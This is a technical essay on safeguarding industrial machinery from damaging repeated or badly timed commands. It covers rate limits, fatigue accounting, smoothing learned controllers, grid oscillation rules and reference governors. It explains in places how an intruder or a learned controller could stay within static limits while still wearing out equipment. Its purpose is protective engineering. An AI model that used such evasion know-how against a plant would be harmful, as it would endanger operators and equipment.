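Reachable sets and peak gain describe how far the machine moves. Wear also depends on how often it moves, which neither static bounds nor rate limits track. An engineer can include damage in the analysis by adding Miner's sum to the plant's state. Because the sum never falls, any bounds that permit a damaging cycle also permit failure once the cycle has been repeated enough times.

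A rate limit can still guarantee a minimum life. If the permitted range is *W* wide and the rate limit is *r*, a full swing from one end to the other and back takes at least 2*W* ÷ *r* seconds. A part that survives *N* such swings therefore lasts at least 2*NW* ÷ *r* seconds, as long as its load follows the command and there is no resonance. Smaller swings can happen more often, but for ordinary fatigue they do less damage in total. With a range of 10 percentage points, a rate limit of 2 points a second and a part that survives a million full swings, the guaranteed life is 116 days. To guarantee 20 years, the rate limit would have to be about 0.03 points a second, and crossing the range would take more than five minutes.

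A setpoint that drifts upwards by 0.01% a minute moves 12,000 times more slowly than a rate limit of 2% a second allows, but in a little over eight hours it still rises 5%, where the static bound stops it. The drift does no harm if the machine can run at the bound indefinitely. It can cause damage if designers set the bound for brief use, for example to let a turbine carry extra load for an hour, because a fixed maximum does not limit how long the machine stays there.

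Separate bounds on each device can exclude a dangerous combination only by also excluding many safe ones. Suppose two 100 kW heaters share a supply that can carry 120 kW. Bounds of 100 kW each allow a total of 200 kW, which would overload the supply. Bounds of 60 kW each prevent this, but they rule out nearly half of the safe combinations, including one heater at full power with the other off. A single 120 kW limit on the total would exclude only the dangerous combinations.

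Kafash and colleagues' method can keep a plant out of a dangerous combination of states, but it does so by tightening each actuator's bound, so it has the same drawback. Some commands, such as opening or closing a breaker, have no range to tighten. The damage in the Aurora test depended on when the breaker closed.

### The case for keeping simple limits

Removing static limits because they miss these attacks would make a plant far easier to damage. A fixed maximum on trusted hardware would have blocked the Stuxnet overspeed, which was a gross violation. Without such a maximum, a single large command might be enough to cause damage, and an intruder would not need to know a machine's natural frequency, its wear or the position of neighbouring equipment.

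Static limits are also simple enough to verify completely. A bound compares a value with a minimum and a maximum, and an engineer can test the values on both sides of each. No comparable test exists for a neural network with millions of parameters. If the supplier retrains the network, its behaviour may change unpredictably, but the limits and the reachable set stay the same. Engineers have to recalculate the reachable set only when the plant changes.

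A check on commands also needs no sensor, which is an advantage over a check on measurements. A maximum on a motor's commanded speed would still work under falsified readings like those at Natanz. The check belongs on separate hardware, like the safety controller in *S3A*, and it has to come after every source of commands.

Tighter limits are not always safer. A rate limit that blocks a harmful oscillation may also delay an emergency response, such as moving a rotor quickly through its critical speeds. It can also make a control loop less stable, because the actuator's corrections arrive late. Operators may widen or switch off a limit that interferes with their work, so a moderate limit that stays in force can protect a plant better than a strict one that people bypass.

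### What official guidance asks for

In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies tell operators to establish safe operating bounds for their devices and to set thresholds for returning to conventional control. Where AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state as points where a person can step in. They also advise that large language models, which can invent plausible but false information, should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial plants.

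The document is voluntary and sets no numerical limits. It gives no method for choosing a bound and does not tell operators to restrict how fast or how often a command may change. It comes closest to addressing harmful sequences when it remarks that, as operators gain experience, their software thresholds can shift from setpoints to detecting increasingly sophisticated faults. The guidance uses bounds partly for detection, since a device that leaves its normal range may reveal that a model has drifted or that someone has interfered with it. An attack that keeps the device within that range would not trigger this warning.

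The Australian Cyber Security Centre's later and broader guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US and other allied countries, covers AI agents, which can interpret a situation and act on it. According to TechInformed, it warns organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access to critical systems and advises starting with low-risk tasks. Restricting access limits which equipment an agent can command, whereas static bounds limit the commands themselves. An agent with no connection to a pump cannot wear it out, so restricting access is the stronger protection wherever a plant can do without the connection.

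*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), from NIST, outlines a planned guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. It lists requirements such as deterministic behaviour (the same inputs always give the same output), graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Its examples include robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers and systems that keep a process stable with verifiable performance guarantees. A reachable-set calculation could supply such a guarantee, but the April 2026 note does not mention one or propose any limits on commands. Sheh and Stanley invite industry to identify where practical guidance is missing.

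Michael Hoffman, an instructor at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives more specific advice. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (2026) describes his survey of industrial organisations, in which 26% of the AI systems in operation could write data or commands back to control systems. For another 26%, the respondents did not know whether they could. The AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor are often separate companies, and none of them documents what the combined system can do. The SANS Institute presented the findings jointly with OPSWAT, a security vendor with an interest in the threat, but the advice is ordinary engineering practice.

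Hoffman recommends four checks between the AI and the controller:

- reject values outside the equipment's limits
- cap how fast values can change
- flag anything outside the normal operating range
- have a person approve safety-related changes.

The first two checks are a static bound and a rate limit. They address the dangers he describes, a setpoint beyond what the equipment can handle and a change too fast for the process to absorb. The 1.3% oscillation in the example would pass both. It would also pass the third check if the normal range is at least that wide. Human approval would stop it only if the plant treated every small setpoint change as safety-related. The operator would then have to judge a new cycle every four seconds, because the oscillation runs at 0.25 Hz.

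## Learned controllers that wear out equipment without an attacker

Small, repeated changes in a command can stay within every fixed limit, and a learned controller may make them without an attacker. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning often jitter, changing their commands rapidly for little or no benefit. The extra movements wear valves, dampers and motors. Researchers can train most of the jitter away, but nothing enforces the learned smoothness once the controller is running.

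### Where the jitter comes from

RL trains a policy, the rule that turns measurements into commands. If the reward leaves out wear, training does not penalise movement. Suppose one policy for the idealised tank's pump holds the speed steady and receives a reward of −10.0 a minute. Another moves the speed 2 points up or down every minute and receives −9.9, because the level stays slightly closer to 3 metres. Training will favour the second policy, which improves the reward by 1% and makes 1,440 speed changes a day.

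The policy is usually a neural network, and training can leave it very sensitive to its inputs. If the tank's level reading flickers by 5 millimetres while the water is still, a policy with a sensitivity of 20 percentage points of pump speed per metre changes its command by 0.1 points. A policy with a sensitivity of 400 points per metre changes it by 2 points, the most that the rate limit allows in a second.

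Exploration worsens the problem because RL adds random noise to each command during training to discover better ones. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) explain in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* that some of the resulting rapidly changing sequences happen to earn high rewards, so training fits the network to them.

Even a perfectly trained policy may switch between extremes. Suppose each extra point of pump speed changes the expected reward by a fixed amount *g*. The best command is then maximum speed if *g* is positive and minimum speed if it is negative. If *g* is close to zero, a slight change in the measurements can reverse its sign and switch the command from 95% to 40%. A rate limit would only turn these jumps into ramps, like the ones that used up the pump's design life in about 25 days.

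The consequences of rapid reversals may not appear in simulation. If a simulated valve moves without friction or delay, a rapid reversal works perfectly. A real valve responds late, so the policy may correct the same error twice and overshoot. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to reach a target and stay within 10 cm of it for a second. Without smoothing, the policy always succeeded in simulation but succeeded on only 3 of 36 targets with the real arm, which oscillated too much to stay near them. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of friction and delay from those of other differences between the simulation and the real setup, such as the camera images.

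### Adding wear to the reward

A simple reward for the pump subtracts the error in the water level and the cost of energy:

*r*(*t*) = −error(*t*) − *α* · energy(*t*)

A version that also accounts for wear subtracts the squared change in the command *a*:

*r*′(*t*) = *r*(*t*) − *λ*[*a*(*t*) − *a*(*t* − 1)]²

The weights *α* and *λ* set how much energy and movement count in the reward. With *λ* = 0.1, each 2-point move lowers the reward by 0.4, so the jittering policy scores −10.3 a minute, which is worse than the steady one. Jittering would still score higher if *λ* were below 0.025. If *λ* were far too high, the pump would hardly respond when the factory drew more water.

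The new term also discourages switching between extremes. A move of size Δ now gains *g*Δ but loses *λ*Δ², so the best move for that step is *g* ÷ (2*λ*). With *g* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.1, the command changes by 1 point instead of jumping to its bound.

Engineers can also penalise the command's acceleration (the difference between successive changes) or its jerk (the difference between successive accelerations). The table gives the penalty per step, before weighting, for two simple commands.

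| Penalty | Quantity that is squared | Command flips between 0 and 1 | Command rises by 1 each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | *a*(*t*) − *a*(*t* − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Acceleration | *a*(*t*) − 2*a*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t* − 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Jerk | *a*(*t*) − 3*a*(*t* − 1) + 3*a*(*t* − 2) − *a*(*t* − 3) | 16 | 0 |

A jerk penalty therefore strongly discourages rapid flipping but permits steady ramps and slow swings. For a smooth swing that takes 60 steps, the jerk penalty is about 1/8,000 of the change penalty. Slow swings can cause fatigue, so a controller with very little jerk may still wear out a pump.

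Ahmed and colleagues compared the three penalties on four standard simulated tasks, training each policy five times. Their results for a simulated two-legged runner show the trade-off:

| Penalty | Reward | Jerk (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,052 | 6.8 |
| Change | 990 | 2.8 |
| Acceleration | 937 | 1.7 |
| Jerk | 725 | 1.4 |

The jerk penalty gave the smoothest commands on all four tasks. It also reduced reward by 31% for the runner and 30% for a simulated hopping robot, although the paper describes the loss as modest. The change penalty removed more than half of the runner's jerk and reduced its reward by 6%. The comparison also favours the jerk penalty because the researchers measured smoothness by jerk and gave all three penalties the same weight, which made the jerk penalty effectively up to 16 times as strong against rapid flipping.

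### Smoother control of heating and cooling

Ahmed and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated two-zone building, using equations they had derived from data on a real one. The policy controlled temperature setpoints and air dampers. They report that smoothing cut equipment switching by 60%, which would make a component last 2.5 times as long if its life depended only on how often it switches.

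The 60% reduction in switching is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define a switching event or give the number of switches before and after. A cut from 1,000 a day to 400 could still leave a compressor with far more starts than it was built for. The energy savings that the paper links to the reduction come from earlier research on other control methods.

Yang and colleagues give much fuller figures for a simulated seven-zone office, which they calibrated with data from a building in Hebei, China. Every five minutes, the controller set a fan in each zone to off, low, medium or high. They tested ten controllers with and without a penalty on changes in fan mode, and measured fluctuation as the sum of each fan's squared changes.

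A penalty proportional to the size of each change reduced the fluctuation of their own controller by 69%, from 6.86 to 2.13. Its energy use and the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants barely changed. The controller predicts how the building would behave if every fan stayed as it was, then compares each possible change with that prediction. This may explain why removing so many movements had so little effect on either measure.

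Fluctuation in the other nine controllers fell by about half to two-thirds, but they used roughly 3 to 9% more energy, and eight of them left more occupants dissatisfied. These nine results don't support the paper's suggestion that smoother control saves energy by avoiding temperature overshoots. Each controller had only three training runs, so some of the individual differences may be due to chance, but energy use rose for all nine.

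Yang and colleagues also tried a logarithmic penalty, which penalizes one large change less than several small ones. Moving a fan from off to high incurs a penalty of 1.39 in one jump but 2.08 in three steps, whereas the proportional penalty is 3 either way. A squared penalty has the opposite effect, at 9 for the jump and 3 for the steps. The proportional penalty worked best in the office, but the right choice for a real machine depends on what wears it. A proportional penalty suits valve packing, which wears with travel, while a contactor needs a penalty on the number of operations.

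### Making the policy less sensitive

A penalty in the reward works indirectly, because the policy has to learn by trial and error that smoother commands bring a higher reward. Xie and colleagues add that designers usually keep the penalty small so that it doesn't interfere with the task, which can make it ineffective on difficult tasks. Designers can instead put the penalty into the training calculation, which adjusts the network directly.

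Xie and colleagues penalise the action Jacobian, a table of how much each command changes when each measurement changes slightly. Training minimises the usual error plus a weight times the sum of the table's squared entries. With an ordinary network, calculating the table made each round of training about 1.5 times slower. They avoided most of this slowdown by using a simpler network that multiplies the measurements by a matrix, because that matrix is the Jacobian.

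Researchers trained a simulated human figure to imitate recorded movements and measured the share of the commands' energy above 10 Hz, roughly the fastest that people can control their movements. In a table-tennis exercise, the Jacobian penalty cut this share from 27% to 1.3%. A reward term that heavily penalized changes in the commands cut it further, to 0.5%, but the same weight made the figure fail to learn a backflip. The Jacobian penalty's advantage was that one weight worked for every movement, although it did not always give the smoothest result.

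Low sensitivity does not guarantee slow commands. To a first approximation, the rate at which a command changes is

*J* · (d*s*/d*t* + d*ε*/d*t*)

where *J* is the sensitivity, *s* the true state and *ε* the sensor noise. In a backflip the state changes so fast that even a small *J* leaves rapid commands, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A building's temperature changes slowly, so sensor noise probably causes more of the jitter there, and reducing *J* should help more.

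An earlier method called L2C2 compares the policy's command in one state with its command in a random nearby state, and penalises the difference. The penalty is heavier when the two states are closer. Its inventor, Taisuke Kobayashi, has since found that it hardly smoothed anything. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, identify three faults:

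- The method judged distance by whichever measurement differed most. With 30 measurements, the largest of 30 random differences averages 97% of the maximum, so nearly every pair counted as distant and received a light penalty.
- Its measure of the difference between commands levelled off when the difference was large, so training had almost no signal for correcting the worst jumps.
- It averaged the penalty over all the data, which let many smooth commands outweigh a few violent ones.

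Correcting only one of the original method's faults made little difference, but leaving one uncorrected made the redesigned method markedly worse. In simulation, the redesigned method gave smoother commands than the original on three tasks with two training algorithms. On a fourth task, which rewarded a simulated robot for walking fast, stronger smoothing made the robot perform worse.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka also tested the redesign on a real four-legged robot. Over ten trials, the redesign reduced joint speeds, torques and estimated mechanical work while following speed commands about as well as the standard policy. When they doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands, the standard policy fell over but the smoothed one kept walking. Smoothness can improve a machine's response to sudden changes, at least when the unsmoothed policy overreacts.

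### Whether sensitivity needs its own penalty

Many smoothing methods combine a penalty on changes over time with another on sensitivity. In *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, Kwak and Hwang (2026) improve the sensitivity penalty by treating states as similar if they could have followed from the same previous state, rather than inventing nearby states at random. In simulation, combining this with a penalty on the command's acceleration cut a standard oscillation score by an average of 43% with one training algorithm and 28% with another.

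In a later paper, Ahn and colleagues, including Kwak and Hwang, argue that a penalty on changes over time can be enough. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls the command in each towards the command in that next state, and so pulls the two commands towards each other. They prove that the average squared difference between the two commands is at most twice the average penalty. This reduces sensitivity to noise only if similar states tend to lead to the same next states, an assumption they support with experiments but do not prove.

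Their method raises the penalty steadily from zero during training, so the policy learns the task first and smooths its commands afterwards. On five simulated tasks with two algorithms, it lowered the oscillation score by an average of 63%. The gradual increase mattered most for a simulated four-legged walker. With one algorithm, applying the full penalty from the start cut the reward from 3,656 to 2,572, while raising the penalty gradually gave a reward of 4,251.

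The results make a good case for the simpler method but probably overstate its lead, because Ahn and colleagues tuned it for these tests and ran most of the older methods, including Kwak and Hwang's, with settings from the earlier paper. On the real robot arm, the new method reached 26 of the 36 targets. An older method that also penalises sensitivity reached 18, but it placed a cube successfully in six of ten attempts, against five for the new method.

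### Filtering the commands

Engineers can also leave the policy alone and filter its output. A common filter moves the actual command *y* a fixed fraction *b* of the way towards the policy's latest command *a*:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *b*[*a*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1)]

With *b* = 0.2, the filter shrinks a command that flips at every step to a ninth of its original size, but it also adds delay. When the policy raises its command steadily, the filtered command follows four steps behind, and after a sudden change it takes five steps to cover two-thirds of the distance. At one command a second, this delay may not matter for a water tank, but it could for a machine that has to react to a disturbance within a second. Xie and colleagues warn that filtering significantly weakens a policy's response to disturbances.

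The filter's delay can also make the policy overshoot, as a slow valve can. Training the policy with the filter in place reduces this risk, though the policy may then learn to exaggerate its commands to compensate. In either case, the filter has little effect on slow swings, passing about 90% of a swing that takes 60 steps.

### What the experiments say about wear

None of these six papers measured wear or reported a machine failing early because its controller jittered. Ahmed and colleagues infer longer life from fewer switching events, while Yang and colleagues say only that smoother control may reduce wear and leave field trials to future work. Kwak and Hwang support the link between oscillation and wear with a review of research on oscillating bearings, but that research did not test learned controllers. Kobayashi and Yamanaka came closest to measuring wear by recording torques and mechanical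 work, but their data cover a few minutes of walking rather than years of service.

The link is still plausible, but these experiments do not show how much longer a real valve or compressor lasts under a smoothed policy. Their percentages also cannot be compared, because the researchers used different measures of smoothness.

### A trained habit and an enforced limit

A smoothness penalty applies only during training. Once the policy is running, nothing calculates the penalty or blocks a command that would have incurred it. An intruder who replaces the policy's commands can therefore move the equipment as fast and as often as the plant's enforced limits allow. A filter would still act on the intruder's commands if it ran on separate hardware after the controller.

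The penalty discourages movement but sets no maximum. In the pump example with *λ* = 0.1, a jump from 40% to 95% adds a penalty of about 300, and the policy may still make the jump if the expected gain is larger. Kobayashi and Yamanaka explain that L2C2 uses a penalty in training instead of a strict limit because each small region of states would need its own limit on sensitivity, and there are far too many regions to set one for each.

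A policy's learned smoothness can also fail in conditions that it did not meet in training. When Ahn and colleagues added noise to the measurements of a simulated hopping robot, the oscillation score of their smoothed policy rose from 0.26 to 1.43, close to the 1.51 that an unsmoothed policy scored with clean measurements. The smoothed policy still oscillated less than the unsmoothed one, which scored 2.50 under the same noise. The noise was severe, at up to half of each measurement's normal variation, but a failing sensor or an intruder who tampers with readings could produce errors as large. A supplier who retrains the policy with a different reward might also remove the smoothness without noticing.

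Smooth commands can still be unsafe. The 1.3% oscillation that made the idealised machine swing by 32% was a smooth wave, and a slow drift towards the edge of the operating range involves almost no change or jerk at any moment. Smoothing penalties mostly remove fast movements, so they do little against a slow resonance unless the designer includes that resonance in the simulator and the reward.

Smoothing has an indirect security benefit because ordinary jitter makes deliberate wear harder to recognise. Suppose a valve reverses an average of 200 times a day under a smooth controller, with a standard deviation of 20, and 5,000 times a day under a jittery one, with a standard deviation of 500. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would respond to 60 extra reversals a day under the smooth controller, but only to 1,500 under the jittery one. Engineers who already blame the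 controller for worn parts may also not look for an intruder, just as frequent breakages at Natanz made it hard to tell sabotage from ordinary failure.

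## Limits based on frequency, history and accumulated damage

Smoothing during training does not enforce any limits once a controller is running. Protecting equipment against repeated or badly timed commands requires dynamic limits, which depend on the frequency, history, timing or combination of commands as well as their present values. A dynamic limit needs memory and often a model of the equipment, so it can fail in ways that a static bound cannot.

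| Limit | What it stores | What it blocks or changes | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden band or notch filter | The last few seconds of the command | Movement near chosen frequencies | Resonance |
| Dwell time or cycle count | The time of the last start, or the number so far | Starts that come too soon or too often | Overheating and switching wear |
| Damage budget | The damage added up from past cycles | Large swings when damage runs ahead of schedule | Fatigue |
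| Rule on order or combination | The steps completed and the state of other devices | A command whose conditions are not met | Bad timing and bad combinations |
| Reference governor | A model, the plant's state and the last approved setpoint | Setpoints whose predicted effect breaks a constraint | Overshoot and resonance |

### Forbidden frequencies

The idealised machine with a mode at 0.25 Hz and a damping ratio of 0.02 swung by 32% when its command oscillated by only 1.3%. A notch filter between the controller and the actuator can remove most of that oscillation. One common form is

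*F*(*s*) = (*s*² + 2*ζω*₀*s* + *ω*₀²) ÷ (*s*² + 2*ζ*′*ω*₀*s* + *ω*₀²)

where *s* is the variable engineers use to describe a system's response at different frequencies, *ζ* is the machine's damping ratio and *ζ*′ is a larger one that the designer chooses. The numerator cancels the machine's own mode, so the machine responds as if its damping ratio were *ζ*′. With *ζ*′ = 0.5, the amplification at resonance falls from 25 to 1.

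The filter also reduces the effect of the worst command, cutting the peak gain from 32 to about 1.4. No sequence of commands within ±5% can then move the machine by more than about 7%, provided the actuator can follow the filter's output. A 5% move settles in about four seconds with the filter, compared with 20 seconds under the rate limit that protected this machine. But the filter has to match the machine's natural frequency. If the true frequency is 10% away from the assumed one, the amplification is about 5, which is still much lower than without a filter.

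A grid operator can measure swings in the power a customer draws and disconnect the customer, though it can't filter that power. PSEG Long Island's *Performance Requirements for Large Loads Connected to the LIPA System* (2026) applies this approach to sites designed to draw 20 MW or more. A relay splits each second of measured power into frequency components 1 Hz apart and averages their sizes over ten seconds. Between 5 and 55 Hz, the range of torsional modes, any two neighbouring components may add up to at most 3.5 MW either side of the average. The limit applies to the sum because an oscillation at 20.5 Hz, for example, splits between two components, and each alone would understate its size. Below 5 Hz, the relay uses longer windows and allows 10 MW for two neighbouring components and 20 MW for the whole band. The relay immediately disconnects any site that exceeds a limit.

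In June, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, proposed simpler wording that would limit power swings between 0.1 and 55 Hz to 10 MW from peak to trough in any five seconds (Zhang and Rose, 2026, *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion*). Yazdanpanah (2025) reproduced a real event with larger swings, in which power oscillated by about 50 MW at roughly 23 Hz, and found that no industry standard defined how large loads should behave at such frequencies.

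Both rules apply the same megawatt limit to every torsional frequency, although a shaft tolerates much larger swings at some frequencies than at others. In *DC-TORQ*, a simulated grid with ten generators could tolerate load swings of hundreds or thousands of megawatts at most frequencies but only 1.17 MW at the worst one. A flat limit strict enough for that frequency would be roughly a hundred times too strict over most of the range. Moving the same load to another point on the grid changed the largest shaft torque more than fourfold. Three of the ten generators twisted most at a frequency that was mainly another generator's mode, so forbidding load swings near a generator's own mode would not fully protect that generator.

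### From a shaft's endurance to a limit on data centres

Hossain and colleagues calculate a limit from the strength of the shaft. They complain that utilities have not solidly justified their own limits, which differ widely. Alberta's draft permits a total change of 160 kW, while American Transmission Company proposes 25 MW for loads above 200 MW. Tesla funded the study and employs two of its five authors. The company sells batteries that can smooth such loads, so it could gain from strict limits.

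Their method begins with a mechanical model of each turbine-generator. From this they calculate *G*(*f*), the stress that an oscillation of 1 MW in the generator's output puts on a shaft section at frequency *f*. The largest oscillation the section can bear indefinitely is then

*P*ₘₐₓ(*f*) = *σ*ₘₐₓ ÷ *G*(*f*)

where *σ*ₘₐₓ is the steel's endurance limit, reduced to allow for the shaft's steady load. The weakest section sets the limit for the whole shaft. A second calculation covers the turbine's blades, which vibrate more when the grid's frequency strays from normal. It allows a deviation of 1.5 Hz, and the lower of the two limits applies.

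This gives a curve with deep dips at the torsional frequencies. A real load contains many frequencies at once, and their stresses may all peak together, so a safe test is

Σ *P*(*f*) ÷ *P*ₘₐₓ(*f*) ≤ 1

Suppose an idealised generator can bear swings of 1 MW at its torsional frequency and 20 MW at another. If its output swings by 0.5 MW at the first and 8 MW at the second, the swings are 0.5 and 0.4 of their limits. These fractions add up to 0.9, which is below 1, so the load passes. Hossain and colleagues then adopt a stricter test that is simpler to apply, in which the sum of all the amplitudes must stay below the lowest point of the curve. The same load fails this test because its amplitudes total 8.5 MW, far above the 1 MW limit. Their final limit therefore no longer varies with frequency, and it rules out many harmless swings.

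In the smallest test system, which had two such generators, the lowest points were 1.17% and 1.02% of their ratings, or 10.56 and 9.18 MW. Siemens Energy, which sells equipment for smoothing loads, suggests a similar 1 to 2% in *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) but calls the figure indicative. These percentages are so low because they apply to changes that repeat at the wrong frequency. For a single sudden change, Hossain and colleagues cite an IEEE working group that considered up to half a generator's rating safe.

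The second step estimates how much of a data centre's swing reaches each generator. The researchers change the load in a power-flow calculation, hold each generator's internal voltage fixed and record the fraction of the change that appears at its terminals. At one connection point, 28.34% of the swing reached the more restrictive generator, so a data centre there could swing by 9.18 MW ÷ 0.2834, or about 32.4 MW. When they simulated a swing of that size exactly at a torsional frequency, the shaft's stress stayed below its limit. The estimate was conservative, as their detailed model allowed a much larger swing of 71 MW. The gap was wider at another connection point, close to two inverter-based plants, where the method allowed 11 MW and the detailed model allowed 74 MW.

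Load limits for data centres on the same grid have to be set together, because their swings add up at the generators. On a larger system with 68 connection points, any one of twelve sites could safely vary its load by between 35 and 84 MW, depending on the site, if the other eleven stayed steady. When all twelve varied their load by these individual limits, with one component of the swings at a generator's torsional frequency, the swings reaching that generator added up to 55.6 MW, well above its limit of 18.8 MW. A fatigue calculation using rainflow counting and Miner's sum predicted that one of the generator's shaft sections would break.

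The researchers then used an optimisation to find the largest total swing that kept every generator within its limit, while guaranteeing each site a minimum share of its individual limit. The twelve site limits fell to between 6 and 13 MW each, and their total fell to about a sixth of the original. Every simulated stress stayed within bounds. The researchers also ran the optimisation on a synthetic 2,000-point model of Texas, which showed that it can handle a large grid. That run is little guide to the real limits in Texas, because the researchers assumed that each generator could bear 1% of its rating.

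All of these results come from simulation. The second step assumes that a generator receives the same share of a swing at every frequency, a simplification that *DC-TORQ* criticises. In the 68-point system, the resulting limits were between 75% and 100% of those from the detailed model, which is encouraging, but other systems may not show the same agreement. The endurance limit also assumes an undamaged shaft, and a shaft that has survived an out-of-phase closing may already be weaker.

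### Minimum waits and cycle counts

Hossain and colleagues' limit is meant to use up no fatigue life, so it needs no record of past loads. Most equipment wears a little with every start or swing, so its limit has to be based on a count of these events or at least require time between them.

For the tank's pump, a rule might require ten minutes between reversals of speed. That permits 72 swings a day instead of 2,880, so the pump reaches its design total of 73,000 after about 2.8 years instead of 25 days. A limit of ten swings a day would keep the pump within that total for the full twenty years. The two limits work best together, since the daily limit alone would allow ten starts in ten minutes, which could overheat a motor.

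Limits can also cap how long a machine stays in a condition meant for brief use, which is the best defence against a setpoint that slowly drifts into that condition. Hossain and colleagues cite an industry guide that combines data from five turbine manufacturers into limits on how long a turbine may run above or below its normal frequency. The Long Island rules let a site exceed its rated demand for short periods, no more than once a day at each of three levels, unless grid operators authorise more.

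### Spending a damage budget

Unlike a simple count, a damage budget gives large load swings more weight than small ones. The software updates Miner's sum while the machine runs. It stores the turning points of the load, pairs them into cycles by rainflow counting, and adds *h*^*m* ÷ *C* for each cycle of range *h*. It then compares the total with a schedule, which allows a part that must last 20 years to use 0.05 of its life each year.

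The designer must also choose the exponent *m*. *Online estimation of driving events and fatigue damage on vehicles* (2016) gives 3 as the standard value when a crack is growing and 5 as a common choice when most of a part's life passes before a crack forms. With an exponent of 5, a cycle half as large counts for about a thirtieth as much damage.

Rainflow counting also registers damage too late for a limit to prevent it, because a large rise in load becomes a complete cycle only when the load falls again. The software can allow for this by counting half of the cycle's damage as the load rises. *Fatigue Estimation Methods Comparison for Wind Turbine Control* (2014) also describes spectral methods, which estimate damage from the load's frequency content without counting cycles. They are most accurate when the load's general pattern stays constant, but an intruder has no reason to keep it constant.

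When accumulated damage runs ahead of schedule, the software can bring it back on schedule by narrowing the permitted range slightly instead of stopping the machine. Narrowing the range by 21% halves the damage from each cycle when *m* = 3, and 7% is enough when *m* = 10.

Damage-aware controllers instead weigh the damage sum against output. This discourages damage but sets no limit on it, as with the ageing cost in battery dispatch.

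### An allowance of 500 starts

Suppose a factory's cooling compressor is limited to 500 starts a year. It normally needs one start a day, and a dwell time keeps starts at least half an hour apart. With no other limits, an intruder can start it 48 times a day and use up the yearly allowance in about ten and a half days. The limit then blocks further starts for the rest of the year, even though the compressor is not yet worn out. The owner can lift the limit, but then the intruder can resume the frequent starts.

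A daily allowance works better. The owner releases one start each day, which uses 365 of the year's 500, and keeps 135 in reserve for emergencies. Only a person at the machine can release a reserved start, using a key. If an intruder uses the day's start just after midnight, the staff have to use a reserved one that morning. If this happens every day, the reserve lasts 135 days, and the year's total still stays within 500. Each morning that the ordinary start fails and someone has to fetch the key, the staff have a chance to notice the attack.

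The daily limit on starts keeps an attacker from wearing out the compressor early, but it lets them make the compressor unavailable by using up the day's starts. That is usually the lesser harm, but on a hot day the factory may need cooling more than it needs to preserve the compressor. One extra start uses a five-hundredth of a year's wear, or about 17.5 hours of the planned life, and refusing it could easily do more harm. When a budget like this runs out, the control system should therefore require confirmation and let a person on site exceed it. A synchronism check on a breaker should allow no override, because a single bad closing can wreck the generator.

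### Order and combination

An interlock records which steps of a sequence are complete and blocks the next step until its conditions are met. For example, one interlock keeps a pump running until its outlet valve has closed. A limit on a combination of devices instead requires calculating a quantity they share, such as the total power of two heaters on one supply.

Some combinations of limits leave a hole or gap in the permitted region. For example, a pump may be allowed to run at full speed if its outlet valve is at least 20% open, and the valve may be allowed to shut if the pump has stopped. A controller that moves the plant in a straight line from one of these states to the other can pass through the dangerous region between them. *Action Governor for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Non-Convex Constraints* (Li, Han and Girard, 2020) proposes software that monitors the controller's commands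 and changes them as little as possible to keep the plant out of such regions.

### Reference governors

A reference governor instead changes the setpoint before it reaches an ordinary controller. At each step it has the last approved setpoint *v* and a newly requested one *r*, and it chooses

*v*(new) = *v* + *κ*(*r* − *v*)

with the largest *κ* between 0 and 1 for which the predicted response never breaks a constraint. If *κ* is 1, the request passes unaltered, and if it is 0, the old setpoint stays.

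Suppose the machine with the 0.25 Hz mode may move by at most 8% and the operator asks for a setpoint of 5%. A lightly damped machine overshoots to nearly twice its new setpoint, so a direct step would take it to about 9.7%. The governor therefore allows only 4.1% at first. Two seconds later the machine reaches the top of its swing, at 8%, and the governor can apply the rest of the change. The machine then swings about 3% either side of 5%, less than before, and settles at 5%. If an intruder alternates the setpoint to build up a resonance, the governor holds back any change that would carry the machine past 8%.

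The guarantee depends on each approved setpoint being safe if the plant holds it from then on. The governor can then always fall back on the last setpoint it approved. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (2026) states this condition and extends the method to permitted regions made of several simple pieces, like the region for the pump and valve above.

Even so, a governor that limits only movement would permit endless swings of just under 8%. To prevent fatigue, an engineer has to add a limit on accumulated damage. The method also relies on the controller beneath it. It suits a learned controller that writes setpoints for conventional loops, but a learned controller that drives the actuators directly needs something like Li and colleagues' action governor.

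### When a limit blocks a needed action

The compressor's refused start illustrates the main objection to dynamic limits. Grid engineers have met the same problem with data centres that disconnect after a set number of voltage dips. Disconnecting protects the site's equipment, but a storm can cause several dips within seconds, and many large sites might then disconnect at the same time. ESIG, an industry group concerned with grid integration, recommends leaving dip counters out of new designs and disabling existing ones. It reports that the Finnish grid operator requires large loads to stay connected through ten short circuits in 90 seconds. The Long Island rules also forbid sites from disconnecting solely because of the number of dips.

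But those rules require a relay that disconnects a site whose power oscillates, and an intruder who controls the load could trigger the relay deliberately. The grid must therefore be able to withstand the disconnection. The rules partly address this by requiring that a sudden loss of the site's demand not raise the local voltage by more than 5% for longer than a second.

Designers can reduce the problem by exempting emergency actions. Long Island's ramping limit of 20 MW a minute applies in normal operation, but a site's connection agreement may allow faster changes in an emergency. A wear limit should never delay a command from the protection system, and blocking a start is safer than blocking a stop. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022) lets operators bypass its reference governor and control the plant directly. Such a bypass needs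 a physical key or switch, because otherwise it would be an intruder's easiest way around the limit.

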